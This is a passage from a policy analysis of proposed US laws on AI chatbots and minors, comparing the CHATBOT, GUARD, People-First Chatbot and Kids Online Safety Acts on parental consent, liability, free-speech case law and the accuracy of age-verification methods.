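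The comparison with cars is good evidence that an industry can survive regulation, but it does not answer the complaint about vagueness. A crash test produces a measurement, but there is no agreed test for whether a chatbot makes a 13-year-old anxious. ITIF's objection is more convincing for information than for design features, because a company could remove the begging character without refusing to discuss eating disorders.

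The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by voice vote on August 5, 2026, the same day it approved the CHATBOT Act. The Senate had passed an earlier version in the previous Congress, but it stalled in the House. As of early December, the full Senate does not appear to have voted on the committee's version. The House's KIDS Act instead requires reasonable policies against four kinds of harm, which do not include suicide or eating disorders: severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, the sale or use of drugs and similar products, and financial deception.

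### The People-First Chatbot Act: a right to sue

Foushee also introduced the People-First Chatbot Act (H.R. 9619) with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, on July 9, 2026. It grew out of a model state bill by the Consumer Federation of America (CFA), EPIC and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. Legislators in seven states had introduced the model bill by July, according to the federation's *CFA Celebrates House Introduction of the People-First Chatbot Act* (2026).

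The bill would require companies to assess their chatbots every month for risks such as suicide attempts and emotional dependence. For users they knew or should have known were minors, companies would have to turn off any feature that created an unreasonable risk of those harms. The FTC would write rules on which features qualified.

If a company left such a feature on, an injured person could sue for actual damages plus a minimum sum set by the U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026):

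| Result of the violation | Minimum added to actual damages |
|---|---|
| Injury of another kind | $50,000 |
| Emotional dependence or compulsive use | $100,000 |
| Death, a suicide attempt or a psychiatric emergency needing urgent treatment | $250,000 |

A court could increase the award up to fivefold if the company acted willfully or knowingly. A company that lost would also pay the plaintiff's legal fees, which would make it easier for a family with little money to find a lawyer.

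A separate provision goes further by letting a user recover actual damages for an injury caused through the use of a chatbot, even if the company had broken no rule and taken all reasonable care. The Raines have to prove either a defect or carelessness. The user would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the injury, so OpenAI could make the same argument about causation that it makes in the Raine case. The provision gives this claim to "a user" and does not specify whether a dead child's parents could bring it.

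Supporters believe the threat of paying damages would make companies design safer chatbots. Meredith Potter of the American Security Fund argued that chatbots are products and that companies should be liable when their chatbots hurt people, as with other products (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce Legislation to Protect Children and Americans’ Privacy*, 2026).

But a company could also avoid the risk by turning minors away. The bill's examples of emotional dependence include a user's distress at the prospect of losing access to the chatbot, and many teenagers might be upset to lose something they used every day. Each successful claim would cost a company at least $100,000, so a small company might decide not to serve teenagers at all, in which case the right to sue would work much like a ban.

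The bill has made the least progress of the three. Its latest action was its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, according to *To require artificial intelligence chatbot providers to provide data privacy and security* (2026) on the tracking site wtfvote.us.

### Who carries the burden

The HSA Coalition supports the CHATBOT Act but has doubts about how much parents can do. It wrote that busy parents had been a "fragile defense" against social media, even with parental controls. It backed mandatory family accounts but conceded that the safeguard "still rests on the vigilance of parents and family".

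Other supporters reply that the Act also gives companies duties that the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce. They are right, but most of those duties in the April text concern the account rather than the chatbot's answers. In August, the committee added duties related to suicide and obscene material, which bring the bill closer to what its critics wanted.

Axios reported in April that OpenAI had given the Cruz–Schatz approach a "thumbs-up", and suggested that more support from AI companies could reinforce parents' fears that the bill is weak. A company's approval is poor evidence that a law would fail. The company might well prefer a law that lets it offer settings instead of paying damages, but it may also like clear rules. The industry is also divided over the Act, and CCIA has raised a long list of objections.

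### Children whose parents do not engage

The bills differ most for a child whose parents take little interest. For a 15-year-old who gives his real age, they would work as follows:

| Bill | His parent never responds | His parent agrees, then does nothing more |
|---|---|---|
| CHATBOT Act | No account | An account with locked protective settings |
| GUARD Act | No companion chatbots | No companion chatbots |
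| Kids Online Safety Act | The service still owes him reasonable care | The service still owes him reasonable care |
| People-First Chatbot Act | The company may not process his chats | He can chat, with harmful features off |

The sponsors' claim about protective defaults holds up well when a parent agrees and then loses interest, but the defaults do not help a boy whose mother works nights and never answers the company's message. He loses a homework tool and can get it back by entering a false birth year, which may leave him with an adult account without the protections.

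The People-First Chatbot Act has a similar weakness because it also relies on parents, even though its supporters want companies to carry the burden. It forbids companies from processing a known minor's chat log without a parent's consent. Read literally, that would stop a chatbot from replying to the minor at all until a parent consented. The right to sue also depends on adults, because a minor generally needs an adult to bring the case. Children with attentive parents would be most likely to use that right, though the threat of lawsuits could make chatbots safer for everyone.

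The GUARD Act does not depend on parents, but it overrides those who have thought carefully about the matter. A mother who wanted her shy son to practice conversation with an artificial character could not allow it, even if she sat beside him. Hawley's side would answer that the dangers are serious enough to justify one rule for all families. Hawley has said that Congress has a "moral duty to enact bright-line rules".

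### Can useful chatbots be told apart from harmful ones?

A ban on AI companions needs a workable definition of one, and ChatGPT is hard to classify. Adam Raine used it for schoolwork and, according to his parents, as a confidant. If ChatGPT counts as a companion because users tell it about their feelings, the GUARD Act would keep teenagers from using a popular homework tool. If it doesn't, the ban would not cover the product in one of the cases that inspired the bill, although the criminal provisions would still apply.

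Cruz described the ban as covering all chatbots, according to the Miami Herald's *Chatbot bills look to address safety fears as midterms loom* (2026). In the same article, Maddie Daly of EFF worried that it would cover an airline's customer service bot that responded with empathy. Her example is not very persuasive, because Hawley's text excludes bots that give only contextualized replies and cannot discuss topics outside a narrow purpose. Cruz's concern is more serious, because a general chatbot can discuss almost anything, including a breakup.

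Hawley called the bill "targeted, tailored" and stressed that companies could still offer minors suitable chatbots for learning and leisure, Duball reports in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. A company might therefore offer teenagers a version that never professes affection or plays a lasting character. The ban would then govern how chatbots for teenagers are designed, and teenagers could still get homework help. But the company would have to decide how that version should respond when a girl writes that she is lonely, because an emotional exchange could turn it back into a companion.

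The CHATBOT Act avoids this problem by applying the same rules to companions and general chatbots, and relies on exemptions to exclude uses such as customer service and education. Tori Hirsch of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation told the Miami Herald that the exemptions were helpful, but that a long list can imply that the law covers every use not on it.

Companies also have an interest in which products the rules cover. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws — while pushing for loopholes*, reported that technology companies were trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. ITIF favors separate categories such as those in the CHAT Act 2.0. These would suit single-purpose products, but a general chatbot can be both a tutor and a confidant.

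### How the approaches could fit together

Two days after introducing the CHATBOT Act, Cruz voted for the GUARD Act, then asked for changes to its ban because he thought some chatbot uses could benefit children, according to The Fulcrum. In May he backed the Kids Online Safety Act, which combines a duty of care with tools for parents. Schiff called the CHATBOT Act a "first step", and he and Curtis later introduced the stricter SAFE KIDS Act.

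Several supporters of the CHATBOT Act want more than parental control. The AFT has also endorsed the People-First Chatbot Act, and its president, Randi Weingarten, wants companies to dismantle manipulative features. Nonnecke works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is also listed as a supporter of the CHATBOT Act.

If the GUARD Act and the CHATBOT Act both became law, a 15-year-old could not use a companion app, but he could use a general chatbot with a parent's consent. The GUARD Act's age checks might help with the CHATBOT Act's knowledge problem. If a company had classified him as a minor when he tried its companion app, it could hardly claim not to know he was a minor when he opened an account on its general chatbot. But the checks only separate adults from minors, so the company might still not know whether a user was 12 or 13, which determines whether he needs a family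 account.

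## The case against a federal mandate: family choice and free speech

Civil liberties groups and technology trade associations argued in the three days up to the Senate Commerce Committee's vote on August 5, 2026, that Congress should not prescribe how families supervise chatbot use. Some of them also warned that the CHATBOT Act raises First Amendment problems. Other critics of the bill want stricter rules for companies.

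### One model of parenting

EFF's *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a letter to the committee, objects that the bill would take decisions about AI away from families. In a separate article, EFF wrote that some parents supervise their children's chats closely, others set general rules, and many are still working out what role AI should play in schoolwork. EFF argues that Congress should not settle the matter by making every company build the same family account.

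The sponsors do not appear to have answered EFF directly, but they present the bill as giving parents more choice. Their summary, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, describes family accounts for teens as an option.

The Act gives parents controls that a company might not otherwise offer, but a parent who wants to relax a teen's locked settings must also accept access to the teen's conversations. EFF's objection is persuasive because a mother who trusts her 17-year-old daughter could not choose a private account with no time limit for her. The sponsors could fix this by letting parents unlock the settings without receiving the conversations.

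### Older teens

EFF also objects to applying COPPA's consent model to high school students. The government does not require 17-year-olds to get a parent's permission to borrow a library book, read Wikipedia or type a question into Google, and EFF sees no reason to require it when they ask a chatbot the same question.

The comparison to a library book is fair when a teen asks a chatbot about the causes of the First World War. It is weaker for a companion app, which can remember a teen's secrets and tell her it loves her. But the Act requires the same consent for the history question as for the companion app.

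EFF overstates its case when it says the bill treats a high school senior like an elementary school student. A 10-year-old must have a family account, while a 17-year-old can have an ordinary account that no parent reads. More accurately, the bill treats a 17-year-old like a 13-year-old. A first-year college student under 18 would need a parent's consent to open a ChatGPT account for her coursework.

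The bill also makes no exception for emancipated minors, whom a court has freed from their parents' control. A similar Nebraska law on social media exempts them. Under the CHATBOT Act, an emancipated 17-year-old living on her own might have no one who could consent for her.

### Fixed product design

The Reason Foundation argues that the bill would fix product design as it stood on the day it became law, and that it assumes one structure suits every chatbot. NetChoice, a technology trade group, similarly objects in its statement *Senate Commerce Committee Markup* that rigid federal mandates would replace flexible parental controls.

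The bill leaves companies more freedom than these critics suggest, since it does not specify how many minutes a time limit should allow or how many messages a chatbot may remember. But it fixes the list of required controls, and some of them may become outdated. For example, the setting that turns off unprompted messages makes sense for a companion app. However, OpenAI began rolling out autonomous agents in ChatGPT in the fall of 2026. Such an agent might usefully remind a student on Sunday night about an essay due the next morning, but the Act could block that reminder in an ordinary teen account.

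Congress would probably have to amend the law to fix such a problem, because the April text does not direct the FTC to write regulations that the agency could later update.

CCIA would prefer "flexible, outcome-based requirements" to a list of settings. But in the same letter, it criticizes the Kids Online Safety Act's duty of care as undefined and asks for clear statutory obligations instead. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a rule requiring companies to offer a time limit, even if rigid, makes clear what they must build.

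### Vague standards

CCIA's main complaint about vagueness is the knowledge standard. A company that has to guess when circumstances "fairly imply" a user's age may protect itself by restricting lawful speech, so CCIA wants Congress to keep only actual knowledge. That would make the law clearer, but it would also reward companies for not looking at obvious signs that a user is ten.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objects to the same standard because it would encourage age checks. According to CADE's *Center for Democracy & Technology urges Senators to rethink approach* (2026), CDT considers the bill less restrictive than the GUARD Act. But CDT pointed out that a company would have to close accounts it "knows" belong to minors who have not met the Act's requirements, and that users it misidentified could not contest the decision. A teacher who often asked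 a chatbot for fourth-grade spelling lists might lose her account and its data because the company mistook her for a child. An appeal process would be simple to add to the bill.

The critics do not agree on an alternative. CDT supports the Youth AI Privacy Act as "a more appropriate approach", although it also wants changes to that bill's knowledge standard. EFF asked the committee to reject both bills and pass a general privacy law that protects adults and minors. Such a law could limit what companies do with a teenager's conversations, but it might not affect what a chatbot writes to a suicidal teenager.

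### Using the law that already exists

In the meantime, EFF wants regulators to use their existing powers. The FTC can already act against deceptive claims about AI products, enforce COPPA, and pursue companies that market unsafe products to families. As an example, EFF points to lawmakers who have urged the FTC to crack down on AI toys that make unsupported educational claims or collect children's data illegally. EFF also suggests that the FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots could guide Congress.

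The lawsuits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October 2026 support EFF's argument, because they rely on laws already in force. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the claims resemble those Meta had recently settled over teenagers' use of social media.

Existing law has gaps, though. COPPA does not protect anyone over 12. A deception case requires a misleading claim or omission, so a company that promised parents very little might avoid liability. The FTC can also challenge unfair practices, but it must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid. That could lead to the same arguments about causation as in the Raine case. The FTC also generally cannot obtain a civil penalty for a first offense unless the company broke a specific rule, which the CHATBOT Act would supply.

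The FTC's inquiry is more than a year old and has no public deadline, so waiting for its results could take a long time.

### Is chatbot output speech?

If a chatbot's replies were not speech, the First Amendment would not protect them, and courts would normally apply only rational basis review to rules about them. That is the easiest of the courts' three tests for a law to pass, because it requires only a reasonable connection to a legitimate government aim, such as protecting children.

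Judge Anne Conway considered the issue in the Setzer case in May 2025. Character.AI compared its chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, according to the law firm Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She did not rule that it was unprotected, and the case settled before she or a higher court could decide.

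The question was still open in October 2026. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University was asking a federal court to reject OpenAI's free speech defense.

AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticizes Conway's ruling, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free speech group FIRE, calls her analysis "cursory". *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that treating AI output as speech is better than letting the government decide what chatbots may write. A commentator in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* gave the example of a law that would bar chatbots from recognizing more than two genders. The example is convincing, since such a law would plainly be an attempt to control what people read, though Conway's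 doubts are understandable because no person chooses the words in a chatbot's reply.

Much of the CHATBOT Act would raise free speech questions even if courts decided that a chatbot's output was not speech. A teenager's own messages are speech, and the consent rule could stop him from sending them. Whether the output is speech matters most for the duties on suicide and obscene material, which directly regulate what a chatbot writes.

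### Can the government require a parent's permission?

Minors have free speech rights, although narrower ones than adults. The leading case on parental permission is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. The Court used strict scrutiny, which normally applies when a law regulates speech because of its content. Few laws pass this test, which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.

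California argued that it was helping parents, who could still buy the games for their children. The Court replied that a state may help enforce a parent's decision, but that this does not give it a general power to keep speech from children until a parent consents. It added that some parents might not object to the games, and that the industry's voluntary ratings already helped parents who did object.

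The CHATBOT Act's consent rule has the same weakness. It would keep a 16-year-old from opening an account whether his parent refused or simply never read the company's email.

Lower courts have disagreed about state laws that require a parent's consent for social media accounts. Federal judges permanently blocked Louisiana from enforcing its law against some companies but declined to block Tennessee's. In December 2025, a federal judge in Texas blocked a law that required parental consent for minors' app downloads, and the state appealed.

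In June 2026, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed a ruling against Ohio's consent requirement for children under 16 (*NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*, 2026). Judge Eric Clay wrote that the law "does not raise meaningful concerns about muting valuable protected discourse". Reason's *6th Circuit Backs Ban on Ohio Minors Using Social Media* (2026) quoted that passage with disbelief.

The ruling helps the CHATBOT Act less than it first appears to. One of the three judges dissented and another agreed only with the result, so neither joined Clay's reasoning. The outcome also depended partly on who had sued. Clay found that NetChoice was not the right party to argue for the rights of child users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Revives Ohio's Social Media Limits for Minors* (2026). A 16-year-old who sued in his own name would avoid that problem. Calvert (2026), in *Flawed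 Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, called the decision an unusual setback for NetChoice. The group was preparing to ask the Supreme Court to review it in October, according to MediaPost's *Ohio Parental Consent Law Unconstitutional, NetChoice Says In SCOTUS Filing* (2026).

### The Nebraska ruling

A ruling from Nebraska nine days later may be a better guide, because the law in that case closely resembles the CHATBOT Act. Nebraska required social media companies to verify ages and get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 opened an account. Parents could revoke consent, read the minor's posts and messages, control the settings and limit time on the service.

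The U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska's *Memorandum and Order* (2026) temporarily blocked the age checks and the consent rule. The judge found that both probably regulated speech based on its content and that neither could survive strict scrutiny. He also noted that the state's expert had discussed the harms of social media without citing scientific evidence on parental monitoring or control. Congress has a similar gap in its evidence, because the main studies of chatbot drift did not test limits set by a parent.

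The judge let Nebraska enforce the rule that gives parents access to messages, because NetChoice had not shown it was unconstitutional. NetChoice appealed that part of the decision in July, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Wants Court To Block Nebraska Minor-Monitoring Law* (2026). NetChoice had not challenged the rules that let parents control settings and time. The parental tools in a family account may therefore be easier to defend than the requirement to get permission first.

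### Which test would apply after *Paxton*?

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify users' ages. It applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law passes if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Court chose this test because minors have no right to see material that is obscene for children, and the burden on adults, who have a right to see it, was only incidental.

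Cruz cited the ruling at the committee meeting to support a separate bill on pornography. Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology site Techdirt, complain that age checks and consent rules are now spreading well beyond adult websites. But *Paxton* does not directly support the CHATBOT Act's consent rule, because most of what teenagers read on chatbots is lawful for them to see.

The test a court applied to the consent rule would probably depend on whether it thought the Act singled out speech by its content. Government lawyers could argue that the Act regulates opening an account, which is a contract, regardless of what the user and the chatbot discuss. Nebraska made a similar argument for its own law and lost. A challenger could point to the Act's exemptions for customer service and educational products, which depend partly on what a chatbot talks about. Nebraska's law also had exemptions,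 including for shopping and career websites.

Intermediate scrutiny would not guarantee success either. A federal judge in Mississippi used that test's language when he found that a state law on minors and social media probably "burdens substantially more speech than is necessary", according to MediaPost's *Mississippi Can't Enforce Social Media Law Against Meta, YouTube And Others*. The Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its age verification and consent requirements while the lawsuit continued, as Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025) noted, but it did not rule that they were constitutional.

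### How the consent rule would fare

Committee staff told Axios in April that they wanted a bill that courts would not strike down. The duty on obscene material looks most likely to survive a court challenge, and the consent rule for teens looks least likely.

The government would have some good arguments for the consent rule. A 15-year-old could still use a chatbot without logging in if the company allowed it, so the rule would not necessarily cut him off completely. His parent could consent without reading his conversations. A challenger who wanted the rule struck down entirely would also have to show, under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), that its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. A court might see more reason to require consent for a romantic companion app than for a chatbot that helps with homework.

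*Brown* is still a serious obstacle, especially for older teens. The rule would be easier to defend if a teen could open an account with protective settings and the company then told his parent, who could close it. The government would then be enforcing a parent's decision.

The rule for children under 13 is easier to defend. COPPA already requires a parent's consent to collect these children's data, and a court would probably accept that a seven-year-old needs more supervision than a 17-year-old. But the court might still ask why a parent could not choose an ordinary account for their child.

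### The design defaults

Of the default settings, a locked time limit carries the most legal risk, because it restricts how much lawful speech a teenager can send and receive. DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026) describes a February ruling against a state law that limited users under 16 to an hour a day by default, though parents could change the limit. The CHATBOT Act's limit would also apply to 17-year-olds, and a parent could change it only by creating a family account. In its letter, EFF argued against restrictive government defaults on First Amendment grounds. The argument was about the Youth AI Privacy Act, but it applies equally well to the CHATBOT Act.

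Blocking purchases raises few free speech problems because it regulates a transaction. Badges and push notifications are harder to classify. A company could argue that they communicate with the user, while the government could argue that they are tools for keeping teenagers on the app. The setting that turns off unprompted messages is more vulnerable to a free speech challenge if chatbot output is speech, because it stops the chatbot from writing those messages.

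The "not a person" label should be fairly safe from a free speech challenge. The Supreme Court gives governments more room to make companies disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell, and nobody disputes that a chatbot is software. A federal judge did block a Colorado law that required social media companies to tell minors about the health effects of using their platforms, finding that it would probably fail strict scrutiny, according to Mealey's *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute* (2025). But people disagree about what those health effects are.

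### The advertising ban

Advertising has less protection than most other speech. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), the government may restrict truthful advertising for a lawful product if the restriction directly advances a substantial interest and is not more extensive than necessary. This is a form of intermediate scrutiny.

Companies would probably cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions in their marketing. The CHATBOT Act also restricts the use of data for marketing. But it protects minors rather than doctors, and it lets companies show them advertisements chosen by age or context, so the restriction would probably survive a similar challenge.

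The ban's main weakness is the exception for a minor's latest prompt. A company could argue that a ban with such a large gap does little to protect minors. Narrowing the exception would protect them better and might also make the ban easier to defend in court.

### The August duties on suicide and obscene material

The duty on obscene material should survive, because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity even when the audience is adult. After *Paxton*, Congress could probably also cover sexual material that is obscene for minors but lawful for adults.

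How easily the suicide duty could be defended against a free speech challenge depends on its wording. In 2014, in the case of a man who had urged people online to kill themselves, the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the parts of a state law that banned encouraging or advising suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it. The decision does not bind federal courts, but the sponsors' descriptions of the bill differ in much the same way. Cruz's phrase, "facilitating suicidal ideation", is broad and might cover a sad poem. A duty to prevent chatbots from "materially assisting" suicide, the Senate Commerce Committee's phrase, would be easier to defend.

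Courts would also probably uphold the duties to give a suicidal teenager a crisis number and to notify a parent. Both add information without stopping anyone from speaking, and a crisis number is not a disputed opinion about health.

### If a court struck down only part of the Act

Nebraska's law has a severability clause, which tells courts to keep the rest of a law if they strike down part of it. That is why the state could still enforce the law's rules on parental tools after losing in court over parental consent. The April text of the CHATBOT Act has no such clause, although courts usually try to keep as much of a federal law as they can anyway.

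If a court struck down only the consent rule, the locked settings for teens might remain in force. But companies have to offer parents a family account only when asking for their consent, so a 16-year-old could open an account with a strict time limit, and no one would have to tell his parents that they could change the limit.

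## Would the Act lead to age and identity checks?

Critics predict that the CHATBOT Act would push companies to check the age of every user, including adults, even though the April text does not require it. They reason as follows:

1. A company's duties depend on whether the user is a child, a teen or an adult.
2. A company can be liable without actually knowing a user's age, because the bill also counts knowledge that the circumstances fairly imply.
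3. Each violation can cost more than $50,000.
4. The safest course is therefore to check everyone.

EFF expects some companies to ask for government identity documents and others to estimate ages from face scans. CCIA told the committee that companies cannot reliably limit their liability without verifying ages. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, opposes the bill for similar reasons. Its *Online safety bills need work to protect privacy, reduce compliance burdens* concedes that the bill does not require identity documents, but predicts that companies would ask for them out of fear.

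### What the bill's privacy clauses do

Under Section 7 of the Senate text, nothing in the Act requires companies to verify ages or collect new data about age. This also applies when the FTC or a state decides whether a company knew a user's age. The FTC therefore could not base a case solely on the lack of an identity check, but it could still argue that the company ignored evidence it already had.

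Companies also need not demand government ID during the consent process, but the bill does not stop them from asking for it.

The August version probably keeps the main disclaimer. CCIA wrote its letter after the latest revisions and still acknowledged that the bill was not intended to require age checks.

### Where the critics' argument is weakest

The first step of the argument is sound. A company could avoid some age questions by giving everyone the same protections, as EFF recommends for privacy. But it can't reasonably require adults to get a parent's permission, so it has to separate minors from adults somehow.

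The second step is also correct, but it gives companies mixed incentives, because the more a company learns about its users' ages, the more evidence the FTC can use against it. CCIA makes this point about the Kids Online Safety Act, arguing that services that collect age data take on liability that others avoid. This argument is hard to reconcile with CCIA's claim that verifying ages is the only reliable protection. A small app that deletes its chats might decide to learn as little as possible about its users' ages.

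Companies have less to fear from the penalties than they might expect from the maximum. COPPA carries the same maximum, and most general-audience services still rely on a typed birth date. But doing so is less risky under COPPA than it would be under the CHATBOT Act, because COPPA's knowledge test is narrower.

The last step is the weakest, because a company can use data it already holds to find users who seem to be minors, then ask only them for proof of age. ChatGPT already works roughly this way.

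### How companies establish age

As of December 2026, companies use five main methods:

| Method | What the user provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declared age | A birth date | A child can lie |
| Age prediction | Nothing extra; software analyzes how the account is used | It makes mistakes and monitors everyone |
| Face scan | A selfie or short video | It is unreliable near an age limit |
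| Identity document | A photo of a passport or driver's license, often with a selfie | It reveals the user's identity, and some people have no document |
| Phone or app store signal | Nothing extra once someone has set an age on the device | It depends on who set up the device |

OpenAI started rolling out age prediction in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists the signals used, including the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day the user is active and usage patterns over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics a person discusses. YouTube uses a similar system, according to Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s*.

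OpenAI moves accounts that appear to belong to minors into ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reported in August that OpenAI was rolling it out to every user under 18 it could detect. To prove their age, an adult placed there by mistake can send a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company, which may ask for both in some countries. They can also skip the check and keep using the teen version.

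Signals from phones could make many of these checks unnecessary. ITIF wants Congress to require phones and computers to offer a "child flag" that a parent switches on once and that apps can read. Apple already lets parents share a child's age range with apps. A California law signed in 2025 goes further. Beginning in 2027, it requires operating systems to ask for a user's age and pass an age bracket to apps. The SAFE KIDS Act, the stricter bill from Curtis and Schiff, also defines a machine-readable "age signal", but in the U.S. Senate text that signal indicates only whether a user is 18.

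This kind of signal would suit the CHATBOT Act well if it also separated children from teens. A company that received a "12 or under" signal would know that the user needed a family account, without collecting identity documents. But the absence of an optional flag would not prove that a user was an adult, because a child might be using a parent's laptop or the parents might never have turned the flag on.

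### How often the methods fail

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, tested six programs in 2024 that estimate age from a photograph of a face. On a large set of visa photographs, the most accurate program was wrong by about three years on average. Error rates were almost always higher for women's faces than for men's. An error of three years can cause a program to classify a 16-year-old as an adult or a 12-year-old as a teen.

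ITIF cites a much more reassuring figure from Yoti, a company that sells age checks: a success rate of 99.3% for people aged 13 to 17. In its published results, Yoti has used that figure for the share of these teens whom its software estimated to be under 25. This is far easier than telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. A company that sets its cutoff at 25 can catch nearly all minors, but it must then ask many people in their early twenties for a document.

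Less is known about age prediction from behavior. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's system had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so at that rate the system would give about 12 million minors the adult version. The 12% figure did not come from an independent test, and OpenAI may have improved the system since.

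The article did not report how often the system mistook adults for minors, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described frustrated adults who had ended up in teen mode and considered the check an invasion of privacy.

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors. If its software misses 12% of the minors, it treats 12,000 of them as adults and correctly flags 88,000. The number of adults it flags depends on a second error rate, for which the table uses three assumed values:

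| Share of adults wrongly flagged | Adults flagged as minors | Adults as a share of all flagged users |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 9% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 34% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 51% |

Because there are nine adults for every minor, even a modest error rate means wrongly flagging many adults as minors. The company could flag fewer adults by requiring stronger evidence that a user is a minor, but it would then miss more minors. OpenAI applies the safer settings when it is unsure of a user's age.

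These numbers also matter for the bill's knowledge standard, because the bill does not settle whether a flag alone counts as knowing that someone is a minor. If a third of the flagged users are adults, a company could argue that it does not. The FTC could respond that the company trusted the flag enough to change the person's account.

The Act also has different rules for 12-year-olds and 13-year-olds, but OpenAI's help page describes only two categories for ChatGPT's age prediction, under 18 and 18 or older. Face scans cannot reliably tell a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old, and many children that age have no photo ID. Companies would probably have to rely on a birth date, a parent or an age signal from the phone.

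### What a wrong guess would cost an adult

A wrong guess about a user's age would matter more under the Act than it does today. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teen now loses some features but keeps the account. If companies treated an age prediction as knowledge under the Act's termination rule, a 30-year-old whom the software had already flagged when the law took effect would have to prove her age or lose her account and its history.

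In the example with a 5% error rate, 45,000 adults per million users could face that choice. They would be a small minority, but the checks would not really be voluntary for them, and the Act would give them no right to appeal.

Age prediction needs some account history, which new accounts lack. At sign-up, the company would have little more than a birth date and perhaps an age signal from the phone. The April text would not require the company to close a teen's new account if the software flagged it a month later, but companies worried about liability might still want firmer evidence at the start. A general age check is therefore most plausible at sign-up, especially for companion apps that have already been sued.

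### How a company would know who the parent is

Parents are more likely than other adults to face a new check. An estimated 13 million American teenagers use chatbots, based on Pew Research Center figures. If they all gave their real ages, companies would need to ask for a parent's consent separately for each chatbot a teenager used.

The Reason Foundation says the bill is vague about how companies should verify that an adult is a teen's parent, and expects this to push them toward collecting government IDs or biometric data. But the bill adopts COPPA's reasonable-efforts standard, so a company would not be liable just because someone fooled it.

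The drawback is that Congress designed COPPA's methods for children under 13, and an older teen could get past several of them:

- **A card payment.** Many 16-year-olds have their own debit cards. The bank would notify the account holder, who might be the teen himself.
- **Multiple-choice questions.** A 17-year-old may know answers that a child of 12 would not, such as his mother's old addresses.
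- **Email and a second message.** Where COPPA allows this method, a teen could create an email address in his father's name and answer both messages.
- **Photo ID and a selfie.** This is harder to fool, but a 19-year-old friend could use his own ID.

Parents may also help their children lie about their age. EFF cites research showing that most younger children who have social media accounts despite the age limits opened them with a parent's consent. A father who finds the consent process a nuisance could tell his daughter to enter an earlier birth year.

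Stronger proof of parenthood would require something like a birth certificate. That would not show who has custody after a divorce or help a legal guardian, whom the bill counts as a parent. Congress has to choose between a check that a determined teenager can beat and one that collects sensitive family records. The bill takes the first approach, which seems right for access to a homework tool. By contrast, Husted's original CHAT Act would have required companies to verify the parental account with a method "reasonably designed to ensure accuracy", according to the U.S. Senate text.

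### What companies did under similar laws

Australia's social media law offers a useful comparison. Since December 10, 2025, it has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Platforms may not accept only government documents as proof of age. Australia's online safety regulator reported in January 2026 that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Meta began with users it already believed were under 16, and offered a face scan or an identity check to those who said they were older.

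Australia's law puts more pressure on companies to establish users' ages than the CHATBOT Act would, yet most adults there did not have to show a document to prove their age. This is good evidence against the prediction that companies would check everyone's ID. Australia's experience also shows that a company can close many accounts using information it already has.

Britain's law requires "highly effective" age checks for pornography. When that requirement took effect in July 2025, services including Reddit and Discord asked British users for a selfie or an identity document before showing them restricted material. Apps that disguise a user's location rose to the top of the download charts. The CHATBOT Act has no such requirement, so Britain's experience is a better guide to what might happen under the GUARD Act.

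Companies can also respond by excluding minors. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats, and introduced age checks to enforce the rule. No federal law required it to do so. A company that excludes minors still needs to identify them, since teenagers can use its product despite the policy.

### When age-check data leaks

EFF's letter to the committee refers to two security failures involving age or identity checks. In October 2025, Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, disclosed that an attacker had accessed data through an outside customer service provider. The company estimated that the breach might have exposed photos of government IDs belonging to about 70,000 users. In 2024, journalists reported that login details for a system at AU10TIX, which verified identities for major online services, had been exposed online for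 more than a year.

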